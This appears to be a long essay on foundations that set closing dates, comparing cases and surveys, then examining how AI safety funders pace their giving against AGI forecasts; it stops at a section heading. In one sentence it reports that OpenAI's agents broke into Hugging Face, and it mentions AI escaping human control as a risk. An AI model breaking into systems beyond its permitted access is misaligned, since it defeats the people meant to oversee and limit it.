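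The foundation could spend its money much faster. At a 5 percent return, $184 billion would support spending of $23.8 billion a year for ten years. *Deseret News* cites an estimate from *The Lancet* that American cuts to PEPFAR, the country's overseas HIV programme, could lead to the deaths of 500,000 children by 2030, and a grant made in 2040 would come too late to help them.

Suzman's view of the crisis adds to the case for spending early. In his February 2026 Gates Foundation letter, *The road to 2045*, he wrote that the loss of aid would have serious effects for "the next few years" but that "generosity can return". If the shortage is temporary, the foundation's money is worth most before aid recovers. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026), Suzman nevertheless decided against a drastic change of strategy, and experts on philanthropy had mixed reactions.

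There are good reasons for a slower pace. A new vaccine can take more than a decade to develop and deliver, and steady funding lets researchers and health ministries plan. A surge of money could also encourage governments to make further cuts, and leave clinics dependent on grants that would soon shrink. These reasons justify spreading research over 20 years, but they are less convincing for existing vaccines and treatments, where the foundation could pay for more now and still afford its research.

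## What the cases share, where they differ, and how good the evidence is

The table compares the eleven main cases.

| Foundation | Who set the date | Main reason | Planned length | Did the date move? | Chief control on spending | Best evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenwald | Founder | Needs change, and trustees hoard money | Up to 25 years after his death | Closed nine years early | The deadline alone | Pupils compared across counties and ages |
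| Aaron Diamond | Founder, then his widow and a new board | To achieve a lot quickly | 10 years | No | Assets that were quick to sell | Accounts of one laboratory's discoveries |
| Markey | Founder | Speed, and trustees she knew | Up to 15 years after her death | No | A deadline in her will | Scholars compared with unsuccessful applicants |
| Whitaker | The foundation's leaders | Larger grants | Closed in 2006, after about 30 years | Unknown | Planning well ahead | Departments that survived |
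| Olin | Founder | Donor intent | As long as people who knew him ran it | No fixed date | The trustees' judgement | Judges' decisions before and after a course |
| Atlantic | Founder and trustees | Results in his lifetime, and large grants | About 15 years | Not after 2002 | Caps on cash payments, from 2009 | Randomised trials in Ireland |
| Brainerd | Founder, then trustees | Urgency, and results in his lifetime | 12 years | No | A level budget | No final evaluation |
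| MAVA | Founder | To let his heirs choose their own causes | Until 2022 | No | Income from share dividends | Surveys of grantees before it closed |
| Chorus | Founder | Not leaving wealth to his children, and urgency | 10 years | No | Grants promised 8 to 10 years ahead | The founder's own account |
| Bezos Earth Fund | Founder | Targets for 2030 | 10 years | Not so far | None evident | Totals granted, not results |
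| Gates | Founder | Urgency and new opportunities | 20 years | Yes, to an earlier year | Annual budget, and a cap on operating costs | Too early to judge |

Founders set nearly all of these closing dates, and their reasons often had as much to do with themselves and their families as with the problem they wanted to solve. When a date moved, it moved earlier, as AVI CHAI's also did after the 2008 crash. Other foundations have extended their dates. Ostrower describes one that had done no planning, ran short of time and needed legal approval to stay open longer.

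The best evidence in the last column is about particular programmes, which a perpetual foundation could also have funded. Researchers would have to compare many foundations to learn anything about the effect of having an end date, and few have tried.

### Comparing limited-life and perpetual foundations

Ostrower's 2009 study comes closest. It drew on the Urban Institute's 2003 survey, which asked 850 foundations how they worked and what they thought made a foundation effective. Ostrower compared the answers of the 70 that planned to close with those of about 650 that planned to last. The institute had not designed the survey to study lifespan, so in 2007 and 2008 she also interviewed 31 board heads and chief executives at 29 foundations that had planned to close or been undecided.

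| Share of foundations that... | Limited-life | Perpetual |
|---|---|---|
| Called the donor's wishes very important (donor dead) | 91% | 65% |
| Called the donor's interests very important in choosing grants (donor dead) | 58% | 37% |
| Often gave grants for general running costs | 46% | 36% |
| Occasionally helped grantees with fundraising | 45% | 33% |
| Rated their own asset management excellent | 24% | 37% |
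| Rated themselves excellent at using their resources for greater impact | 33% | 23% |

The gap in the first row is large, and it remained after Ostrower controlled for the foundations' size and age. Where the donor was still alive, she found no significant difference. This fits the argument that a closing date protects donor intent after the donor's death, but does not prove it, because trustees who care most about a donor's wishes are also the most likely to choose to close. Some of the trustees she interviewed had closed for that reason. The foundations also reported only how important the donor's wishes were to them, and nobody checked whether their grants followed those wishes.

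The low ratings for asset management may reflect a shift into safer investments rather than poor investing. Leaders of limited-life foundations told Ostrower that this shift had held back their returns, and even a manager who handles it correctly will earn less than a perpetual foundation in a good year for markets.

For donors who hope that closing will help them do more good, the last row matters most, but the difference there is not statistically significant. With only 70 limited-life foundations in the sample, the gap would have had to reach about 12 percentage points to be significant. Ostrower's result therefore neither confirms nor rules out that limited-life foundations have more impact. It is also based on the foundations' opinions of themselves.

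The two groups gave similar answers on most other questions. Limited-life foundations were no more likely to make long-term grants or to work in fewer fields, which counts against the common claim that a deadline makes a foundation more focused. One person who had worked with two closing foundations said nobody could have told from their grants that they were spending down. More than a third of those interviewed said the end date had not influenced them, and over half had not planned for the closure.

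Ostrower found that foundations rarely connected their lifespan to their mission. Most treated closing as a personal preference. One exception was a donor who thought the problems in his field were too pressing for him to hold on to the money. Another foundation avoided a subject because it did not expect to make a difference before it closed.

The Fund for Democratic Communities, a small foundation in North Carolina, is a clearer exception. It worked on climate change and inequality, and its co-founder Marnie Thompson questioned how long people had left to solve these problems, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *More Foundations Are Opting Out of Perpetuity*. The fund therefore decided to spend everything in ten years. Thompson told Loh and Buteau that it then missed its spending targets four years in a row because it lacked the relationships and well-developed projects to spend the money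 effectively.

### Later interviews and surveys

For their 2017 study, Loh and Buteau started with Duke University's list of limited-life foundations. They invited the leaders of 18 that had staff and planned to close by 2026 to be interviewed, and 11 agreed. The leaders agreed on only two of the nine subjects discussed. Most said they were closing to have more impact, and most wanted to preserve a record of what they had learned. On the other subjects, they often made opposite choices. For example, the S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation grew from nine employees to a peak of 40 to handle the extra spending, while Brainerd kept its staff the same size.

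Donor intent was the leading reason in Ostrower's interviews but came up much less in Loh and Buteau's. Florino, who has worked for Atlantic and the Philanthropy Roundtable, writes in *From Alpha to Omega* that this surprised her, and suggests that donors may be reluctant to seem to put their own values above the public good. The choice of foundations may also explain the difference, because some of Ostrower's kept their plans private, while all of Loh and Buteau's were on a public list. A foundation that announces its closing publicly has more reason to give a public-spirited motive for it.

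Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors later ran a larger but weaker survey with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. Its report, *Strategic Time Horizons* (2020), uses answers collected in 2019 from 150 organisations, only 29 of which were limited-life. The researchers circulated a link through their own contacts and other philanthropy networks, and they warn that the answers may not be representative.

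Of the 29, 79 percent believed that limiting their life had helped them fulfil their mission more effectively, and the same share were very satisfied with the decision. But so were 78 percent of the 27 perpetual foundations that had considered closing and decided against it. Leaders seem to approve of whichever course they took, so their satisfaction is a poor guide for a donor who is still deciding.

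The most useful answers came from the nine organisations that had switched from perpetual to limited life, because they could describe what had changed. Eight were encouraging other funders to support their grantees after they closed, seven were making fewer but larger grants, and five had narrowed their geographic or programme areas. This suggests that deciding to close can change how a foundation works, contrary to what many of Ostrower's interviewees said. But nine organisations are too few to be sure, and they may have wanted to make these changes anyway.

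Surveys like this one also miss the foundations that have already closed. None of the respondents founded before the 1980s had started with a limited life, compared with 44 percent of those founded in the 2010s. The researchers treat this as a rising trend, but a limited-life foundation that opened in 1950 would probably have closed long before 2019, so the contrast would look much the same even if donors had chosen limited life at a steady rate all along.

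In the most recent large survey, by the National Center for Family Philanthropy, only 28 percent of family foundations had decided to last forever. Another 26 percent had not set a limit but reconsidered the question from time to time, up from 18 percent five years earlier, and 32 percent had made no decision. Many foundations that outsiders call perpetual have therefore never decided to last forever.

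### Missing foundations and interested funders

Researchers have mostly studied large, well-known foundations, so almost nothing is known about how well the typical limited-life foundation does. A 2008 survey summarised by Atlantic Philanthropies found that the family foundations most likely to limit their lifespans were small and had no staff. Ostrower's survey covered only foundations with staff. Her interviews started with the largest and included none with less than $20 million, although nearly half of the limited-life foundations in her survey had less than $10 million.

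Foundations that gave up their plan to close are missing too, because they don't appear on lists of limited-life foundations. Their leaders may not remember the plan. When Ostrower contacted foundations that had described themselves as undecided in 2003, 8 of 22 said they planned to last forever and could not recall the question ever being open. Staff turnover may explain some of this, but it is still a reason for caution about relying on leaders' memories of why their foundation chose a date.

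Closing foundations have also paid for much of the research. The Bechtel foundation funded Loh and Buteau's study and helped choose the questions, and the leaders Loh and Buteau interviewed commented on a draft. Atlantic funded Ostrower's study and Duke's histories, and supported the survey by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. It awarded a further $315,000 in 2009 for research on its strategy, according to Atlantic Philanthropies' web page *Atlantic Spend Down Study*. Atlantic's chief executive wrote the foreword to the case studies that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors published in 2021.

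Ostrower reported the weak result on impact despite this funding. The funders' influence is easier to see in the choice of subject. A foundation that has decided to close wants to know how to do it well and has little use for a study of whether it should. Florino notes that the field focuses more on how foundations close than on why. The Johnson Center's *Time-Limited Foundations*, based on meetings of chief executives since 2019, sets aside the reasons for closing. A more recent study from the centre again covers a single foundation.

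Supporters of perpetual foundations have interests as well. In a survey of foundation chief executives that Loh and Buteau cite, spending down ranked 23rd out of 24 practices for its promise to increase impact. Most large foundations do not plan to close, so for many of these executives, spending down would mean eventually losing their jobs. Buchanan (2026), in *A Call for Higher Payout from a Believer in Perpetual Foundations*, prefers foundations with long horizons but praises "great and powerful examples" of those that spend down. Most of the evidence on both sides consists of individual examples.

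### Patterns with several cases behind them, and with one

The best-supported pattern is that market crashes endanger foundations that plan to close. Rosenwald's fund ran into trouble after 1929, as did Atlantic, AVI CHAI and the Bronfman foundation after 2008. A foundation with a short life has little time to recover its losses, so the conclusion does not depend on these four being typical.

Several cases also support putting a closing date in a binding document. Aaron Diamond's directors planned to ignore a letter, while Markey's trustees obeyed a will. Ostrower met a trustee who argued that his board could satisfy the donor's rule by closing the foundation and moving its assets into a new one that the same family controlled. Trustees elsewhere looked for a legal way around their closing date and found none.

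Late planning is also common. It happened at Atlantic, at MAVA and at more than half of the foundations Ostrower interviewed, but there is less evidence that it does harm. Atlantic's leaders concluded that they should have started winding down its older programmes several years earlier, and MAVA's grantees were slow to believe that its money would end. But the trustee whose foundation had to extend its life thought it had been right to wait, because announcing the closure brought a flood of requests.

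Work has outlasted its funder in several cases where a lasting institution agreed in advance to pay for it, including Rosenwald's schools, Markey's laboratories and Whitaker's departments. These cases show that the method can work, but not how often it fails.

Some of the most practical lessons each come from a single foundation. Only Atlantic's experience shows how caps on cash payments can rescue a spend-down, or how a grantee can take private equity in place of cash. Only Chorus promised most of its money eight or more years ahead, and the account of how that went comes from its founder. The Diamond foundation saved time by building a laboratory without partners, but it had a gifted scientist and a widow with her own fortune to support the work later. Another funder could reasonably try any of these methods without expecting the same result.

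No case shows that an end date makes each dollar do more good. People who have run limited-life foundations often believe it does, but no published study seems to have compared similar foundations with and without an end date and measured what their grants achieved. A researcher could match foundations by size, age and cause before some of them decided to close, then follow their grantees for years. Some doubt would remain even then, because donors who choose to close their foundations may differ from other donors in ambition or impatience.

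It would at least collect evidence from grantees, who have the most reason to notice the difference. In 2009 Ostrower asked how grantees see a closing foundation. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Advancing Knowledge and Practice About Foundation Spend Down*, which describes another research grant, lists the short- and long-term effects on grantees among the questions to explore. MAVA's surveys are among the few attempts to answer such questions, and they ended before the foundation's last grantees had to manage without it.

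## How AI safety funders set their pace of spending now

AI safety work aims to prevent harms such as AI systems helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Researchers study how AI systems behave and test them for dangerous abilities, and policy groups press governments to regulate them. A few very rich donors pay for much of this work. They include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that Moskovitz's foundation supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety.

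Many people in the field think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, could arrive within a few years. If they are right, a closing date like the Gates Foundation's would be far too late. Yet none of the main funders appears to have set a closing date.

### Moskovitz and Tuna

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. It has no staff and relies on grant recommendations from Coefficient Giving (known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which also advises other donors. The couple have given away more than $5 billion, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. The largest share has gone to global health.

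Of the main AI safety funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz have said most clearly that they want to spend fast. They aim to donate as much as they can as quickly as they can, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). Tuna told Stanford PACS that they were approaching "a spend-down rate", but she named no end date. Both are in their early forties, so this amounts to an intention to give within their lifetimes.

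Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025 and Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion. At a 5 percent return, that $21 billion would earn about $1.05 billion a year, so it would shrink only if giving exceeded that amount. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient directed just over $1 billion in 2025, more than $200 million of it from other donors. That leaves roughly $800 million from Good Ventures, which was not enough to shrink the total.

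They may have passed it in 2026. GiveWell, which recommends health charities, reports that Coefficient committed $175 million to its recommendations for the year, partly because Good Ventures wanted to spend faster. Coefficient expected this to be a little over 10 percent of its giving, which implies a total of about $1.6 billion. If Good Ventures again supplies four-fifths of that, it will give about $1.3 billion. To spend the whole $21 billion, the couple would have to give $1.7 billion a year over 20 years, $2.7 billion a year over ten, or $4.9 billion a year over five.

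AI safety receives a small but growing part of this money. Coefficient's grants for technical research on AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. But its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in March 2026 that its AI giving might not rise much that year, because he was willing to use some of his staff's limited time to help start organisations that could spend much larger sums in 2027 and 2028. In September 2026 Coefficient published a call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, for the same purpose.

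Berger also admitted that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress better than he had. A Coefficient employee is now building a team to prepare for the possibility of AGI arriving soon. But helping to create organisations that will be ready in 2028 is a good use of scarce staff time only if they will still have important work to do then.

### Tallinn, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders

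Tallinn gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks outside recommenders to assess applications. Its grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn has said about half of his giving does not appear in the fund's published list. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but that by 2025 there were many, and some were growing too large for the fund to support.

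Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. His pace therefore depends on what his investments are worth and when he can sell them. He does not appear to have set an end date for his giving.

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It has promised to give $25 billion but has not said by when. In 2026 it announced that it would give at least $1 billion over the following year. Only part of this money is for AI safety, because the foundation also funds medical research and community projects. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, in Spear's, reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in April 2026, so a quarter of it was worth about $213 billion. The planned $1 billion is about 0.5 percent of that, a tenth of the 5 percent that American law requires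 an ordinary private foundation to pay out each year.

The essay *$1 billion is not enough* argues that this contradicts OpenAI's own forecasts. If the company expects AGI within five years, its foundation should provisionally plan to spend everything within a decade. At a 5 percent return, that would mean spending about $28 billion a year. A reader replied that a new foundation cannot spend that much well, since Coefficient needed more than ten years to direct its first $4 billion. That is a fair defence of a slow first year, but it does not explain why the foundation has published no timetable for later years.

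The largest pledges come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, their pledges were worth about $38 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.) When Anthropic went public that November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the pledges were worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

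The price then dropped. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that Anthropic was worth just over $1 trillion a few days after its shares began trading on 19 November. At that value, the same pledges would come to about $75 billion. The pledges are voluntary, and the founders can withdraw them. Anthropic separately plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund.

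| Funder | Given or promised | Stated pace | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Over $5 billion given, to all causes | As quickly as they can | None, but in effect within their lifetimes |
| Tallinn | $41 million through his fund in 2024, and other grants | As his investments pay off | None |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion promised | At least $1 billion in the first year, then no timetable | None |
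| Anthropic's founders | 80 percent of their wealth promised | No timetable | None |

### Wealth in shares that donors cannot yet sell

Much of this wealth is in shares of AI companies, and a donor cannot pay a researcher's salary with shares in a private company. Until a company lists on a stock exchange, its shareholders can usually sell only when it arranges a sale. According to Transformer, Anthropic first let employees sell shares in February 2026 and capped the total at $6 billion, less than 2 percent of the company's value at the time. Even after the November listing, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

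Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. In an online discussion of that investment, he said that illiquidity was a big constraint on his giving, and that his policy of investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds would not work well if AGI came very soon. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, of which $900 million is in shares that he cannot sell for two years. If AGI arrives in 18 months, he can spend only $100 million before then. The Atlantic Philanthropies avoided a similar problem by giving its private equity to Cornell University, but a small research group given such shares could not wait two years to pay its staff.

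There is still a good argument for the policy. Tallinn says his giving is needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should rise most. A donor who holds them will therefore have more money in the more dangerous situation than in the one where there is more time. The hedge fails if AI advances so fast that he cannot sell the shares soon enough. People have also asked Tallinn why someone worried about AI would help to finance it. He accepts that the criticism is fair, but replies that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere.

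Moskovitz also has some exposure to Anthropic, though he moved his stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes India estimated in November 2025 that the stake was worth $500 million. Forbes later estimated that it was at most 0.8 percent of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. A 0.8 percent stake would be worth about $8 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion.

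If AI companies crashed, several funders would lose money at the same time, as Julius Rosenwald and his fund both did when Sears shares collapsed. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people in the field how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One thought the chance was "not that low" and reported a 10 percent estimate from Claude. Another suggested that a crash might do little harm, since money for AI safety would be much less useful if AI had stalled.

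That argument has some merit, because a stall would give researchers more time. But they would still need salaries in the meantime. If their organisations closed, the field would have to rebuild them before progress resumed.

The next wave of giving depends on the same share prices. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports an interview in which Berger projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. A philanthropy consultant told Spear's that he had not yet seen hard evidence of billions being committed.

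Stan also points out that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. For example, the nonprofit Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety has lost one large funder without warning. In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried and others at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the FTX Future Fund. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, much of it to reduce the risks from AI and pandemics, and it approved grants unusually quickly. FTX collapsed in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

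Some people had left their jobs to start AI safety organisations because so much money seemed to be available. They then had to compete with many more applicants for roughly the amount of funding that had existed before. Those who had already received their grants were better off than those who had only been promised money, though the bankruptcy's administrators later recovered some of what the fund had paid.

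Fraud destroyed the Future Fund, and its speed did not. But its grantees had no time to prepare, whereas Atlantic's had years.

### Why some donors want to spend now

The most practical argument for giving early is that giving more later cannot make up for lost time. An organisation has to find good staff, learn what works and earn the trust of officials and AI companies, and a larger grant speeds this up only a little. Political opportunities also pass, so a donor who cannot sell shares until 2028 cannot use the proceeds to influence how a law is written in 2027.

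Berger's best example is MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. In 2019, Coefficient gave $250,000 to its forerunner, then a side project run by people connected with a student initiative at Stanford. The first MATS cohort had five fellows. The programme now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 fellows each, and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

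Berger chose MATS as an example because it succeeded, so it does not show how early grants usually turn out. The programme admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and some of those admitted would probably have entered the field anyway. Many Markey Scholars would likewise have succeeded without their awards. MATS does show how long growth can take, which supports giving early but also counts against starting slow-growing organisations now if AGI is only two or three years away.

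Other donors have also responded to the expected increase in funding. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, reasoned that if charities will soon have much more money, each dollar is worth more to them now. He and his wife had given half of their income since 2014. In 2025 they drew on savings to give 81 percent, as he explained in a discussion of *donating 80 while it still counts*. Their net worth still rose by 18 percent after inflation, so they had the same difficulty as Moskovitz and Tuna on a much smaller scale.

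Kaufman's reasoning depends on the money arriving. If it does not, charities that grew because they expected it will later be short of funds, and a donor who kept some savings can help them.

### Why MacAskill would hold most of the money back

In Forethought's podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson make the opposite case, that donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion and should not treat the arrival of AGI as a deadline. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress that could begin once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.

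They argue that a donor who takes AGI seriously should expect AI investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because the market has not priced AGI in. They also argue that charities grow slowly today largely because they cannot hire enough skilled people. Once AI can fully replace a human researcher, a donor could pay for the equivalent of thousands at once to work on defences against pandemics, or on understanding how AI systems reach their answers. For a while, donors who adapt faster than large institutions may also find extraordinary bargains.

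MacAskill has suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away about 5 percent of its money by the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding charitable projects, replied with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, which proposes 30 to 50 percent. A donor with $10 billion would give away about $500 million under the first proposal and $3 billion to $5 billion under the second.

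Manifund's main objection is that other donors own AI shares too. Suppose philanthropists give $2 billion this year and one donor supplies half of it. If she waits until her $1 billion has grown tenfold, she will have $10 billion. But if another $100 billion a year of expected giving is also in AI shares and grows tenfold, her $10 billion will be part of about $1 trillion, and her share will have fallen from 50 percent to 1 percent.

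This assumes that a donor's influence depends only on her share of the total. On that assumption, waiting makes sense only if a year of philanthropy during the intelligence explosion matters more than 50 times as much as a year now. MacAskill could reasonably believe that it will. The $100 billion is also an estimate for philanthropy of every kind, and perhaps few of those donors will choose the causes he cares about. Still, the example shows that a high return helps a donor less when everyone else earns it too.

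Manifund also objects that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to work out how to control AI looks like letting AI take over. It would rather spend while people still have power. A donor could answer that buying AI labour for a particular task is different from letting AI set the strategy. That answer is less convincing for MacAskill's suggestion that a donor might let a trustworthy AI run the whole foundation.

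Mowshowitz is harsher, arguing in a passage quoted in *Contra MacAskill* that later money will be "vastly less impactful" because humanity will either have lost already or be winning and have plenty of funding. According to a reader's comment, the deeper disagreement is over how much a donor can still influence after the immediate danger has passed. MacAskill thinks it will be a great deal, because even if humanity survives, the future could turn out far better or far worse. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe has much less reason to wait.

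Forethought lists several weaknesses in the case for waiting. A richer world may offer fewer good opportunities, and new money may crowd out old. Donors' values may also change while they save. To guard against this, MacAskill and Davidson would have donors irrevocably give the money to independent foundations bound by a constitution. Lucille Markey's trustees obeyed her will, which gives some support for that remedy. MacAskill and Davidson also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill worries most that learning to give well at a large scale may require years of real-world trial and error, which no amount of AI labour can shorten.

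A donor who waits must also be able to sell at the right moment. An intelligence explosion might last only months, and a donor whose shares were locked up for half a year could miss much of it. Donors who follow MacAskill's advice therefore need assets they can sell quickly, which rules out some of the investments most likely to grow a hundredfold.

The 5 percent rule is another obstacle, because it would normally require a private foundation to give away at least 15 percent from 2027 through 2029. A donor who wanted to give only 5 percent in that time would have to keep most of the money outside the foundation.

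The two sides partly agree, although their percentages differ. MacAskill accepts that there are good opportunities now, worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he especially favours grants that will help donors give more and better later. Manifund replies that ordinary grants often do this already, because they create organisations and teach donors what works. In one simple formal model of the choice, the best spending rate is higher if AGI is likely to come sooner, but it never exceeds about 5 percent of capital a year.

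Moskovitz and Tuna are closer to Manifund in practice. If they kept giving $1.3 billion a year from 2026 to 2029, they would spend about $5.2 billion, a quarter of the $21 billion they had in late 2025. But most of that would go to causes other than AI safety, and if their investments did well, they could still be richer at the end of 2029 than they are now.

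## Planning around a forecast instead of a chosen date

The Markey trust's deadline was 24 July 1997, 15 years after Lucille Markey's death, regardless of what happened in medical research. The 2030 climate target is also fixed. Funders who want to spend their money before AGI arrives have only other people's forecasts, which differ by decades and can shift by years within a few months. A foundation that falls behind can sometimes extend its closing date, but doing so would not give an AI safety funder more time before AGI.

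### How far the forecasts differ and move

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one asks when a "weakly general" AI will appear, meaning a single system that can do things such as solve the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026, down from October 2042 a year earlier. In December 2024, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026. By June 2026 it had slipped to June 2028, but that October it was September 2027.

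The harder question is closer to what most people mean by AGI. According to Longterm Wiki, a system must pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, and assemble an intricate model car. It must also average 90 percent on a test covering many academic subjects and solve 90 percent of a set of programming problems on the first attempt. The median date in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has moved earlier, then later, then earlier again. The last column below applies the level-payment formula to $1 billion earning 5 percent, with the time left rounded to whole years.

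| Forecast | Median date | Even chance of falling between | Level payment until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 and April 2043 | $173 million a year |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 and April 2038 | $231 million a year |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 and June 2041 | $173 million a year |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 and October 2036 | $282 million a year |

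A funder that started with $1 billion in October 2026 would have planned to spend 63 percent more each year than one that started with the same amount in June. Yet the October forecasters still gave a one in four chance that AGI would come after October 2036.

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, uses different milestones. It defines an Automated Coder as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, and AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They also moved their AGI dates about a year and a half earlier.

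Kokotajlo had previously moved the other way. He was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the story's timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when he began writing.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates again. It also clarified that its forecasts assume AI will develop as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow AI down, AGI will arrive later than forecast. This complicates planning for a funder of campaigns to regulate AI, because if those campaigns succeed, they could push back the date it is planning around.

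A simple model from the same update shows how much these dates depend on a few estimates. It starts from the speed-up that AI gives programmers at AI companies, which Kokotajlo puts at 2, meaning they work twice as fast. He estimates that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The time remaining is then

months = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

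which gives about May 2028. But the present speed-up is hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a figure between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought its method understated the benefit. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030. People who agree about everything else in the model can therefore differ by two years because they disagree about how useful AI is today.

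Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expect AGI much later. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Together these answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047 under the same assumption.

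The panel may be underestimating how fast AI is improving. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. In May, before the survey closed, METR estimated that one model had already reached 3.1 hours.

A funder with $1 billion and a 2050 deadline could spend only $72 million a year, about a quarter of what it could spend if it planned around the latest Metaculus median. Different definitions explain some of this gap, but forecasters' past accuracy does little to help a funder choose between the forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 developments about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups can expect the same future test scores but interpret them differently.

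Waiting for better information may not help much either. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project said another year of data would probably reduce their uncertainty but could easily increase it, especially if AGI came to look further away.

A funder needs to know when its grants will stop making a difference, and none of these forecasts quite predicts that. An AI that cannot build a model car might still help somebody make a biological weapon. And if MacAskill is right that donors should hold most of their money back, the arrival of AGI is not a deadline for spending it.

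### Two plans that turn out to be wrong

Suppose a funder with $1 billion expects AGI in five years. At a 5 percent return, it can spend $231 million a year. After three years it has $429 million left, and its forecast moves to year ten. It can now spend only $74 million a year over the remaining seven years, a 68 percent cut.

A second funder also has $1 billion but expects AGI in ten years, so it spends $130 million a year. AGI arrives at the end of year five, when the funder has paid out $648 million and still has $561 million. If it had known the date, it could have paid out $1.15 billion before AGI arrived.

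A funder could avoid the sudden cut by spending 23.1 percent of its remaining assets every year. That is the share a five-year plan spends in its first year, so the funder would always act as if AGI were five years away. It would spend $231 million in the first year and 18 percent less each year after that. If AGI came at the end of year five, the funder would have paid out $806 million and have $369 million left. If AGI came at the end of year ten, the funder would still have $136 million, though by then it would be spending only $38 million a year.

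Some foundations have varied how fast they spend without setting an end date. The HKH Foundation had a flexible payout rate and gave a third more to encourage civic engagement before the 2004 American elections, according to Atlantic Philanthropies. It knew when the elections would be, which made the increase much easier to time.

### Which mistake costs more

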